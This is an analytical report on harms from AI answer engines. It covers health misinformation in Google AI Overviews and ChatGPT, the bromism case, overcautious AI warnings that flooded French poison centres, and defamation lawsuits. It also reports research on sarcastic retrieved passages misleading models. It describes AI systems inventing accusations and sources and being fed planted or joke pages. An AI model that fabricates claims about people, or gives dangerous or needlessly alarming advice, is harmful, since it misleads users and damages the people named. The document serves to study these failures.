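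The chatbot advice about the bins and the aromatic water had no source on the web, so neither case shows an answer engine misreading one. Filtering out satire or linking more clearly to sources would not have helped.

Carpineti reported in 2024 that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had confused the destroying angel with a white button mushroom. The destroying angel is one of the most poisonous mushrooms in the world and can destroy the liver and kidneys. Carpineti doesn't say who asked or whether anyone ate one. Gemini misidentified a mushroom, so the case is little evidence of how it handled its sources.

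### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, August 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT. He had no psychiatric history and came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily.

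His blood test appeared to show too much chloride because it was picking up bromide, a chemically similar substance that doctors once prescribed as a sedative and now rarely see. After talking to poison control specialists, the doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

As he recovered, the man said he had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him. Everything he found was about eating less sodium, so he decided to try removing the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after his discharge he was stable without medication.

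The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT and write that they will "never be able to know with certainty" what answer he received. He recalled reading there that chloride can be swapped with bromide. The doctors add that this swap was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

They also asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. As they describe it, their question didn't mention food. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

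Later accounts make the story sound more certain than the case report does. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says outright that the chatbot suggested the swap to the patient, and that it gave bromide again when the doctors asked about removing chloride from the diet. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says the man was following the chatbot's advice, although it also quotes the doctors' admission that they never saw that advice. The case report supports only that he consulted ChatGPT, remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, and ate it. The later accounts omit the doctors' guess about cleaning, much as an AI overview omits a condition from its source.

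If that guess is right, ChatGPT's answer was missing a condition, because bromide can replace chloride in some uses but not in food. If the man had told ChatGPT that he wanted something to eat, the answer was simply wrong, which is far worse. Either way, the report mentions no web page or joke. ChatGPT was only one of several causes. The man had studied nutrition at college, distilled his own water and kept to a diet so restrictive that he was short of several vitamins. The evidence supports little more than the words "influenced by" in the report's title.

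According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI first responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The company also said that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and to train its products to send people to professionals.

The models have improved since then. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None repeated the bromide mistake. He called the answers good and thought the remaining problem was what they left out. One person's trial can't show that the error has gone for good, but it suggests that the 2025 case is a poor guide to how a current chatbot would answer a question about salt.

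### What the health charities found

The best-known criticism of Google's health answers is a Guardian investigation published on 2 January 2026. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), the newspaper found one overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, another that gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests, and a third that wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind told the newspaper that the answers on eating disorders and psychosis included "very dangerous advice", as Tangermann reports in *Google’s AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous “Health” Advice*.

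British charities had collected several of these examples months earlier. Representatives of 70 health organisations met online in March 2025, and the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information, included their concerns in *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, dated that May. In it, the charities explain what was wrong with each answer. They did not release the document to the public until January 2026, according to the British Liver Trust (2026).

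Pancreatic Cancer UK says the overview's advice to avoid high-fat food was the exact opposite of what it should have been, because many patients need such food to gain or maintain weight. Those who lose too much weight may be unable to have treatment, so following the advice could shorten their lives. The charity doesn't say where the advice came from. The model may have applied common advice for the general public to patients for whom it is wrong, but that is a guess.

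The liver answer is easier to explain because the British Liver Trust looked at its sources. The search "What is the normal range for liver blood tests" returned numbers with little explanation. Three of the references were American and one was Indian. Both countries use different standards from the United Kingdom, and the charity says the figures could differ from the British ones by up to a factor of ten. The first summary was accurate only for adult men.

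Even correct numbers would have needed a further warning that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, and that a fifth of those with results outside the range have a healthy liver. A patient in the first group could skip a follow-up appointment after reading the overview, while one in the second could worry needlessly. The overview's numbers are a clear example of a missing condition, since a number can be right for a man in one country and wrong for a woman in another.

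In Mind's example about mania, an overview stated that mania lasts for a week, when an episode has to last *at least* a week to count as mania. The charity feared that people would put off getting help. In its example about eating disorders, the overview recommended severe calorie restriction, which Mind blamed on the large amount of poor nutrition advice online. The web has many pages on dieting, so the topic is hardly a data void, and a system that looks for agreement among those pages will find plenty of it.

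Mind also tried "I'm being spied on", which people sometimes search for during a psychotic episode. The overview focused on identifying the spy and taking the matter seriously. That could be sound advice for someone with a stalker, but it may encourage a delusion in someone who is ill. Editing the sources would not solve this, because the right advice depends on the person searching.

The problem persisted the following summer. Between May and July 2026, researchers at Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Google's AI features on accounts set up for children. Their report, *Google Search* (2026), found answers that reinforced signs of psychosis and validated disordered eating. In one test, a user wrote about no longer needing an email account "after im gone", and the AI Overview explained how to give a relative access to it. Google said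 that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media had not checked those changes before publishing. Because researchers ran these searches as tests, the results show that the answers were dangerous but not that anyone was harmed.

Google first responded to the Guardian's findings by saying that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the vast majority of overviews were factual. It later told Gizmodo (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026) that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that in many of them "the information was not inaccurate and was also supported by high quality websites". It added that it works on broad improvements where overviews miss some context.

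The second reply doesn't really contradict the charities, at least about the liver tests. An American laboratory's range can be correct and supported by a good website, yet still lead a British patient to the wrong conclusion. Google was defending the sources for its answers, while the British Liver Trust was complaining about what the answers left out. The reply is a weaker defence of the pancreatic diet advice, which the charity says was itself backwards.

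Later in January, Google removed the overviews for two wordings of the liver question, and Gizmodo confirmed that both searches now returned short extracts from ordinary results. The British Liver Trust welcomed the change but warned that other wordings could still produce a misleading overview. The rocks answer had also resurfaced in 2024 when the question was reworded.

An overview treated two separate forms of multiple sclerosis as consecutive stages of the disease. The MS Society, a charity for people with the condition, corrected it by publishing a web page that answered the exact question. But the charity had noticed the error only by chance, and the charities' report says they don't have the resources to keep looking for such mistakes.

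News emerged in March 2026 that Google had removed another health feature, What People Suggest. It had used AI to collect tips from people with the same condition on Reddit, Quora and X, which left it highly exposed to sarcasm and bad advice. According to TechSpot, Google told reporters that the decision had nothing to do with safety or quality, so the removal is not an admission that the tips had hurt anyone.

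### Who has been hurt

Of these cases, only the bromide poisoning has medical records of an injury, and only the patient has seen what the chatbot said. The accounts of the overviews on liver tests and pancreatic cancer describe how patients could be harmed but don't identify any who were. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, doesn't identify one either. It is based on press coverage, and its AI-written summary repeats the experts' warnings. Counting such entries would therefore measure how often newspapers write about dangerous answers.

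The near misses are also an unrepresentative sample, because the Alexa and bin-cleaning answers became public only through people who knew enough chemistry to object to them.

DeVerna and colleagues argue that injuries from AI health advice are hard to see because they leave no record. A doctor's advice goes into a chart, a harmful drug produces an adverse-event report, and a misleading advertisement stays where a regulator can find it. Only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. The user may also never connect the injury to the advice. Someone who gets a diagnosis a year late because an answer wrongly reassured them about a symptom may not remember the search.

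The bromide case nearly went unrecorded in this way. On arrival, the man reported taking no medicines or supplements. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only once he was well enough to tell them. They published the case because awareness of bromism has faded while bromide has become easier to buy online. If he had given himself a common illness, a journal might have had little reason to publish the case.

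Chlorine gas was already a common problem before AI Overviews launched in 2024. In 2023, American poison centres recorded more than 5,300 exposures from people combining household cleaning products, according to ALiEM's *What toxic gas is created by mixing these two household products?*, a quiz on a teaching site for emergency doctors. If AI answers now caused another 50 cases a year, the total would rise by less than 1%, too little to notice.

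The individual records probably wouldn't help either. When someone coughing in a bathroom calls, the person who answers needs to know which products the caller mixed and how the caller feels, but has no medical reason to ask where the idea came from. Many people never call. The Missouri Poison Center says that when bleach has reacted with urine, which contains ammonia, fresh air usually relieves the symptoms and only a small percentage of cases need medical attention. People who recover this way without calling won't appear in any figures.

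None of this shows that many injuries or deaths have gone unrecorded. The lack of records is equally consistent with a handful of injuries, and when an AI answer correctly warns somebody against a mixture, that goes unrecorded too. The evidence doesn't support claims that overviews have already killed people, or that they are harmless because nobody has identified a victim.

France is the only place where poison centres have reported a visible effect, and the trouble there came from too much caution. *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* (Antipov, 2026) draws on French television and newspaper reports from November 2026. Calls to the poison centre in Marseille had doubled since July, to about 200 a day. In July and August they had risen by 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon and 22% in Toulouse. Staff blamed chatbots and the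 introduction of AI Overviews in French search, which advised people to call a poison centre at the slightest doubt. A junior doctor in Marseille gave the example of a caller who had found an insect in a cabbage, removed it, then washed, cooked and eaten the cabbage.

The timing fits the staff's explanation but doesn't prove it, and the figures don't separate calls prompted by an AI answer from the rest. In Paris, though, staff said that at least half of callers had consulted Google or ChatGPT first, and some callers apologised for ringing because an AI warning had frightened them. Needless calls take time from people who have swallowed something dangerous. The French centres asked their health ministry for another €2 million a year, but they don't want to discourage anyone from calling because they could miss a real poisoning.

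The French calls also show that people will say where they got their advice. If poison centres routinely asked for the source and recorded it, they could begin to count both the people who had followed a dangerous AI answer and those who had been frightened by a cautious one.

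## Cases in which statements were attributed to named people

When an AI answer contains a false claim about a named person, that person can check it, complain and sue. A lawsuit usually provides better evidence than a screenshot on social media, because the complaint quotes the answer and the company has to respond. The complaint may also give the plaintiff's own figure for the damage.

Answer engines can arrive at such claims in at least four ways:

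- reporting a person's joke about themselves as a fact about them
- passing on a joke as advice under its author's name
- taking a fictional expert for a real one
- attaching facts about one person to somebody else of the same name

Google credited the advice to eat rocks to geologists, but the Onion had made up both the experts and their recommendation. An engine can also generate an accusation that no page contains, and several of the plaintiffs who have sued Google allege that this happened.

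### Chuck Wendig's cat

In December 2025 the American novelist Chuck Wendig, who doesn't own a cat, asked Google whether he had one. According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb*, the overview answered that he had a cat named Boomba and credited a site called "Wengie Wiki". Wengie is the stage name of an Australian YouTuber, so the model may have confused the two.

In response to further searches, Google claimed that Boomba had died and that Wendig had adopted a cat called Franken. It cited Wendig's blog for this, but PC Gamer searched the blog and found neither name. In other overviews, Google claimed that Wendig had cancer and had publicly converted to Christianity.

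Wendig wrote about all this on the blog and ended with a cat he had made up, Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who was "definitely real", wore a little top hat and spoke limited Cantonese. Six weeks later Google was presenting that cat as fact too. A reader could not have told the two errors apart, but the model seems to have invented Boomba's death, whereas Sir Mewlington came from Wendig's own post.

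By 19 February 2026, the overview had changed and now called the cat a joke, as Wendig showed on his blog, Terribleminds (2026). He feigned outrage, swore that the cat existed, and added an owl and an emu for "any bots or scrapers". The next day, a reader asked Google whether Wendig was allergic to cats and copied the answer into the comments. According to the answer, Wendig had "confirmed" in a blog post that month that he owned Sir Mewlington despite his allergy.

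Wendig guessed that the correction came from PC Gamer's article, which gave Google a serious explanation of the joke. If so, the article helped only with searches that led to it, and the question about allergies led to Wendig's new post instead. He was openly trying to fool the AI by then, so the case doesn't show how often an AI takes an innocent joke seriously. But saying that an author "confirmed" something would make any joke look like a serious claim. Wendig did write that he owned the cat, so the credit is accurate, but the overview presents him as giving sincere evidence about his household.

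### Forum posts as "Expert Advice"

On 6 May 2026 Google announced a panel in its AI answers that previews online discussions, social media posts and other first-hand sources. Budaraju (2026) wrote in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google was adding the panel because people increasingly look for advice from others. Somebody who wants to photograph the northern lights might see quotations from a photography forum about exposure times, with links to the full conversation. Google adds a creator's name, a handle or the name of the community to help readers decide which discussions to open. In *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, Google also promised a carousel of similar material for some searches.

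The panel's title caused most of the argument. Google's sample image showed the title "Expert Advice" above quotations from forums, WordPress blogs and Reddit, according to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*. Google then told Engadget that the title varies. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* gives "Community Perspectives" as another title that may appear, depending on the query and the response.

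MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* (2026) objected that Google had not explained how it decides who is an expert, beyond suggesting that anyone who has visited a place or experienced an event might count. One MacRumors reader commented that "Expert advice" and "Reddit" don't belong in the same zip code.

The objection is a good one, because Google doesn't call these people experts in its own post. Its heading for the feature is "Get advice from people who have been there". A reader looking for exposure times mostly wants that kind of experience. Someone who has taken a drug can describe how it felt, but that doesn't qualify them to recommend a dose. Unlike "Expert Advice", "Community Perspectives" is an accurate title for both kinds of post.

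Quoting people directly solves part of the problem with AI summaries. The panel would show bassoon_widow's joke about sinking cakes in her own words, with her username and a link, and some readers would get it. Others would miss it without the rest of the thread, and an "Expert Advice" heading would encourage them to take her seriously. The glue tip would probably have fooled fewer people with the name Fucksmith beside it, but an ordinary username wouldn't make a deadpan post about blinker fluid look any more suspicious.

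These articles date from the launch, so they contain predictions of trouble but no examples. The clearest case of a joke credited to its author as advice is still the June 2024 overview that cited Katie Notopoulos for her glue pizza, long before the panel existed.

### Invented executives and a false footballer

Justin Elliott, a reporter at the American news organisation ProPublica, came across what look like fictional experts while investigating a Texas businessman in 2026. He describes this in ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026). Shortly before publication, his team checked Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company the businessman had incorporated. Its website described a multinational with more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs around the world. Elliott briefly feared he had missed a major business.

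The site had biographies of a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a vice president for sustainability named Dr Sofia Rossi. The reporters could not find any of them elsewhere, and their LinkedIn links were dead. The company's Texas phone numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The team found a leftover message in the site's code inviting the user to request a missing feature in the "next prompt". They traced the site to a company that sells an AI website builder. The company is legally real, but Elliott concluded that everything on its website appeared to be fictional.

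Google's overview nevertheless described the company as genuine. When Elliott searched for an award mentioned on the site, the overview listed Brownsville among "recent notable recipients" and credited it with rapid expansion. Hardly anyone else would have written about that award, so the search was another data void, this one containing a marketing page instead of a joke.

Elliott's case only partly belongs with the fictional experts. The overviews he describes endorsed the company and its award, but he doesn't report one that named Dr Rossi or credited her with an opinion. Still, an engine that accepts a website's account of its own company may well accept its staff page too. The Onion wanted readers to recognise its geologists as invented, whereas nothing on the Brownsville site signals that Dr Rossi may not exist. Elliott's team became suspicious only after phone calls, a look at the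 code and a domain search.

In a fraud case from August 2026, federal prosecutors accuse Daejon Love, 35, of posing as an American football player for the San Francisco 49ers or as a wealthy Swiss property investor. They say that he met women through dating apps and introduced Taylor Chan, 18, as his investment adviser. Police arrested the two men in Idaho, and both face charges of conspiracy and wire fraud, according to KTVU's *Man accused of posing as San Francisco 49er to scam women* (2026). The alleged losses total about $1.3 million among at least 26 women, and no court has yet tested the accusations.

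Some of the women grew suspicious and looked Love up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, quotes a court document in which investigators say that, because of his false social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a real 49ers player. Love also allegedly shared a screenshot on Instagram of a Google AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team.

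The word "poisoned" in the headline goes further than the passage from the court document, which blames Love's posts but does not allege that he wrote them to manipulate an AI. The passage also doesn't give the number of women who saw an overview, so nobody can say how much of the $1.3 million depended on one. According to Fortune (2026), the government dates the scheme to February 2022, more than two years before AI Overviews launched, so it evidently could work without them. The overviews are serious because of when they appeared. A woman who searches for her boyfriend's name because she doubts him is doing what fraud warnings recommend, and a false answer at that point may persuade her to stop checking.

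### Ashley MacIsaac and the wrong convictions

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, said in December 2025 that he had lost a concert because of an AI Overview. The Sipekne'katik First Nation had confronted him with the overview and cancelled the booking, CKOM reported. According to the overview, he had convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and was on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation later publicly apologised to him.

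MacIsaac said the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to Seek Your Sounds. The news reports don't identify those articles, but context stripping could easily produce the error. Newspapers usually give a person's full name once and then use only the surname, so a passage from the middle of a court report would contain "MacIsaac" and the conviction but not the first name that distinguishes the two men. A similar confusion in 2024 gave dead presidents the graduation dates of their namesakes at the University of Wisconsin.

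A Canadian fiddler sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports his argument that the company was liable for "foreseeable republication", meaning that whoever publishes a defamatory claim is also responsible when others predictably repeat it. Google had said in December that its overviews change often and that it uses cases where they misinterpret web content to improve its systems.

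MacIsaac's side filed a notice ending the suit on 29 July 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). The Canadian Press confirmed that the case was over (2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*). The suit ended without a judgment, so it supports neither side on the law. The cancelled concert and the apology are still unusually good evidence of harm, because an organisation with no stake in the lawsuit acted on the overview and then publicly admitted its mistake.

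### Wolf River Electric and a lawsuit that did not exist

In September 2024, staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, read in a Google answer that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company says there was no such lawsuit against it. The complaint accompanying Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) reproduces the answer at length. The answer attributed the accusations, which included high-pressure selling and contracts with hidden fees, to "recent news reports".

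Google cited four pages. One was the attorney general's April 2022 announcement of a real lawsuit against solar companies and lenders. It listed ten parties, and Wolf River was not among them. A KROC News story about the same lawsuit didn't mention Wolf River either. The other two pages were a customer review and a *Star Tribune* article about Minnesota homeowners who had complained of huge hidden fees.

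Wolf River states that its name never appears in the announcement or the KROC story, but it says only that the accusations don't appear in the *Star Tribune* article. That article may therefore have mentioned Wolf River in some other connection, and the model may have combined the name with a lawsuit described on another page. That would resemble the MacIsaac error, except that the companies shared an industry rather than a name.

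The details changed from one search to the next. In one answer the attorney general was "currently" suing Wolf River, while another dated the suit to 2022 and added a promise of a free cruise. A third listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although the company lends no money.

Google's autocomplete also suggested the lawsuit to people who typed the company's name, offering "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Google says such suggestions reflect real searches, so worried customers may have helped create them, but the lawsuit they referred to didn't exist. In 2024 Google partly blamed nonsensical searches for its worst answers, but in this case its own search box suggested the search.

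Wolf River's salespeople noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, and former customers told the company they had backed out after searching on Google, according to PPC Land. One customer ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive had told them the claims were false, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The loss of the single contract is much easier to believe than those totals, since a solar company can lose sales for many reasons.

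The Volokh Conspiracy considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier AI libel suits, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real financial loss. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to the Minnesota state court where it began, because Google had waited almost three months to move it to federal court and the deadline was thirty days. The order concerned only that delay, not whether the overviews were defamatory.

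### Robby Starbuck and Google's chatbots

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He is asking for $15 million, according to PPC Land. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October that year. According to these statements, multiple women had accused him of sexual assault, he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Some answers mentioned an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Starbuck alleges that the tools also invented their sources. In the ruling on Google's motion to dismiss, the judge noted that Google doesn't contend that the statements are true (Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

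That ruling groups several products as "Google AI" and names Bard, Gemini and Gemma, which are chatbots or the models behind them. If Starbuck's account is right, there was no joke for them to misread or namesake to confuse him with. The case therefore has little bearing on how AI Overviews treat web pages, but it matters a good deal to the question of whether Google is legally responsible for what its models write.

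Google responded that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and had not named anyone who was misled. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) also quotes Starbuck's lawyer, who called that argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that the company had acted with "actual malice", or that he had suffered damage. Actual malice, the test for public figures in American defamation law, means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. On 24 July 2026 the judge rejected all three arguments and let the case continue.

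At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could possibly win, so the decision doesn't establish that Starbuck's allegations are true. Starbuck said that two people had asked him about false claims they got from Google's AI. He also cited a figure, generated by the AI itself, of 2,843,917 users who had received falsehoods about him. Google pointed out that he wanted the court to disbelieve the AI's output about him but believe this number. The judge replied that the number was at least possible, and took the same view of an alleged AI response stating that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him.

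Outside a courtroom, neither the chatbot's claims about its audience nor its confession deserves much weight, because a chatbot that can make up a criminal record can make those up too. The warnings Starbuck says he gave Google are better evidence. He says he complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The judge hadn't seen the letters, so he didn't know which falsehoods they identified. If they identified the same accusations, Google would find it harder to argue that nobody there knew. Starbuck will still have to prove by clear and convincing evidence what the responsible people at Google knew.

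On damage, the judge accepted his account of emotional distress, including his fear that someone will attack his family over crimes he didn't commit. In late July 2026 the case was heading for discovery, when both sides must hand over evidence.

### Two German rulings

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for false statements in AI Overviews. Two publishing companies had found that a search for one company's name with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a fraud scheme, returned an overview accusing that company of disreputable business practices. The alleged practices included luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and billing them after phone calls that never took place.

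According to PPC Land, the court found that some of the claims appeared in none of the pages Google cited, including claims that linked the publishers to other named companies. Like the Wolf River answers, these overviews linked one business to the alleged misdeeds of others. The query was about fraud, which may have steered the system towards complaints, whoever they were about.

The publishers had sent Google a formal letter on 2 February. Google replied from its complaints address that it could not process the letter and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later the same search still produced a similar overview, and Google did not ask for more information until 24 February. The publishers were seeking an order to stop the claims, so the case was not about compensation for lost business. They got a preliminary injunction, under which Google risks a fine of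 up to €250,000 for each violation. Security Management reported that Google would appeal, and the company stressed that the decision was not final.

In an earlier German case, the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled in September 2025 against plastic surgeons who had objected to a Google overview about medical procedures. It found that the text, read as a whole, was not false, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview.

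Courts have also disagreed about how much a warning label protects a company. In Munich, Google argued that it had labeled the text as AI-generated and possibly wrong, and that readers could check the links. The judges answered that many people only skim, and that nothing in the overview gave those readers a reason to doubt it. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the evidence showed that users had seen warnings about mistakes. Google relied on that decision against Starbuck. The Delaware judge postponed the question because there was no evidence yet of which warnings Google had shown to whom.

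### Google's words or somebody else's

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a forum user defames a baker, the baker can sue the user but generally not the forum or the search engine that links to the post. The service loses this protection for information that it creates or develops, even in part. An AI Overview is hard to classify under this rule because its content comes from other people's pages but its wording is generated by the model.

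The argument for protection is that an overview is a new form of search result. Search engines have always selected and shortened what others wrote, and the links beside an overview show where the material came from. Google argued much the same under European law in Munich, saying that it only aggregated third-party information and asserted nothing itself. A spokesperson described overviews as "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". Google also wanted the court to treat it as a host or an ordinary search engine, which would have to act only after someone reported an obvious violation.

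A plaintiff can respond that the model generated the words, and that if a claim is on none of the cited pages, no other person provided it. The Munich judges accepted a practical version of this argument. The publishers could not sue the owners of the cited pages for something those pages didn't contain, so if Google weren't responsible, nobody would be. They added that only Google controls the system, and that people need search engines to find their way around the internet, but don't need AI Overviews.

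American judges already have a test that could distinguish these cases. In a 2008 decision about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Wrongly saying that Wolf River was part of a lawsuit against other companies looks like that kind of contribution. Accurately summarising a newspaper that had made the same mistake looks much less like one, if at all, because the harmful claim would have come from the newspaper.

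Jokes fall between the two. Suppose a satirical site publishes an absurd crime story about a real mayor. Its readers know the story isn't true, so the mayor would struggle to win a case against the site. A Google overview then repeats the story in a neutral tone as news. Google could argue that every detail came from the satirist. The mayor could reply that Google made those details defamatory by removing the signs of a joke. The mayor's argument seems stronger, but neither the Wolf River nor the Starbuck ruling addresses it.

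Google has a better defence when it quotes a page verbatim. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered an ordinary search result in which an extract placed Colin O'Kroley's name right after the words "indecency with a child". The extract came from a list of court cases, and the crime belonged to the case listed before his. The court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had displayed text from somebody else's page without adding to it. MacIsaac suffered much the same kind of confusion, but from a newly written sentence rather than a shortened quotation.

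On that reasoning, Section 230 would probably protect the quotations in the panel of May 2026, because forum members wrote the words and can be held responsible for them. The heading "Expert Advice" is different because no forum member wrote it. It is Google's statement about a person, and Google can't attribute it to Reddit. Even so, it is doubtful that the heading could make Google liable for a bad tip, since calling somebody an expert is partly an opinion and bad advice is not the same as defamation.

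Google may also find it hard to use all its possible defenses at once. If an overview is Google's own speech, the company can invoke the free-speech rules that require public figures to prove actual malice, but it weakens its claim that someone else provided the information. The Munich court also denied Google free-speech protection, reasoning that the statements were the product of an algorithm and not a person's opinion. Google has so far avoided choosing between these defenses in the Starbuck case. Its motion to dismiss did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of that motion that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge took no position on the larger question.

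## Experiments on whether models recognise jokes and invented pages

When Google's AI overview suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had misread a joke or had never received the parts of the thread that showed it was one. Laboratory experiments can get closer to an answer because the researchers choose what the model reads and know in advance what is true. In other tests, someone publishes an invented page on the open web and waits to see which live systems repeat it. These tests are more realistic, but outsiders again cannot see what the model received.

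### Sarcastic copies of Wikipedia

Reichman and colleagues believed they were the first to test how models read sarcasm in retrieved passages when they first posted their work in 2024. They gave news stories about Google's overviews as one reason for the study. They took questions from Natural Questions, a widely used set with answers in Wikipedia, and had five language models rewrite the relevant passages in a subtly sarcastic voice. Some rewrites kept the facts. For others, a model falsified the passage, including the answer if it was there, before a model added the sarcasm.

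In an invented example, the question is when a bridge opened, and Wikipedia gives the year as 1932. The accurate version might read "The bridge finally opened in 1932, since nobody was in any hurry to cross the river." The distorted version might be the same sentence with 1947 instead.

To see whether a search would find such passages, the researchers added about a million of them to the Wikipedia collection and ran the questions through three retrieval systems. Sarcastic passages made up 4.5% of the enlarged collection. They took 9.7% of the first places in one system, 11.8% in another and 16.2% in the third. Dividing the lowest and highest of these by the share of the collection gives the over-representation:

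$$\frac{9.7}{4.5}\approx 2.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{16.2}{4.5}=3.6$$

The way the researchers built the collection explains the figures at least as well as a preference for sarcasm in the search systems would. They made the sarcastic passages by rewriting ones that a retrieval system had already picked for the test questions, while most of the rest of the collection was about something else. Rewrites of those passages in any tone would have appeared in the top results more often than their share of the collection would predict. If every picked passage had one sarcastic copy, and the new wording didn't affect the scores, the copies would come first about half the time. They came first much less often, so the rewriting probably lowered the passages' rankings. The result does show that a sarcastic tone doesn't keep a passage on the right subject out of the top results.

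The researchers then gave four models the top ten passages for each question. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Passages given to the model | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B | Mistral-8B | Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.6 | 50.9 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| Accurate sarcasm throughout | 45.4 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 47.0 |
| Distorted sarcasm placed before the correct passage | 41.4 | 45.0 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
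| Distorted sarcasm where the search ranked it | 41.6 | 46.2 | 41.3 | 44.4 |

Sarcastic text that was factually accurate had little effect on the models' scores. Llama2-70B's fell by two percentage points, and Mistral-Large's rose slightly. Sarcasm usually leaves names and dates intact, so tone alone had little chance of misleading the models on these questions.

Distorted sarcasm placed just before the correct passage lowered every model's accuracy by between 2.5 and 5.9 points. When the researchers moved it behind the correct passage, Llama2-7B got 45.5% of the answers right, practically the same as with no sarcasm. They attributed this to language models tending to give more weight to text that comes early. In an answer engine, that would favour whatever the search ranks first, which in a data void may well be the joke.

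### Three remedies

Reichman and colleagues tried to help the models in three ways. They added an instruction to consider the intent behind a passage as well as its words. They tagged each passage as sarcastic or not, using a separate program trained on sarcastic Reddit comments. Finally, they had another model rewrite the passages in a neutral tone before the answering model read them.

Llama2-7B benefited from the instruction. With distorted sarcasm in front of the correct passage, its accuracy rose from 41.4% to 45.8% with the instruction alone and to 43.8% with the tags alone. In the main results, accuracy with both was 48.2%. That figure seems to depend on where the tag goes, because in a separate comparison accuracy was 48.0% with the tag after the passage and 45.8% with the tag before it.

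The same combination made Llama2-70B less accurate in all four conditions, including the one without any sarcasm, where it fell from 50.9% to 47.6%. Reichman and colleagues write that the prompt improved this model by 3.9%, but that figure is the average relative gain in a different part of their table, where they had also rewritten the passages in a neutral tone. The Mistral models' scores changed by little more than a point in either direction. A warning about tone can therefore make one model less accurate while it helps a smaller one from the same family.

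Neutral rewriting worked best on accurate sarcastic passages, where it raised Llama2-70B's score from 48.9% to 52.3%. It helped less with false passages. Llama2-7B's score fell from 48.2% with the instruction and tags to 45.1% when the researchers added the rewriting. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Reading with Intent*, found the same pattern across four models. Neutral rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 2.8% when the sarcastic passages were accurate and changed it by less than half a percent when they were distorted.

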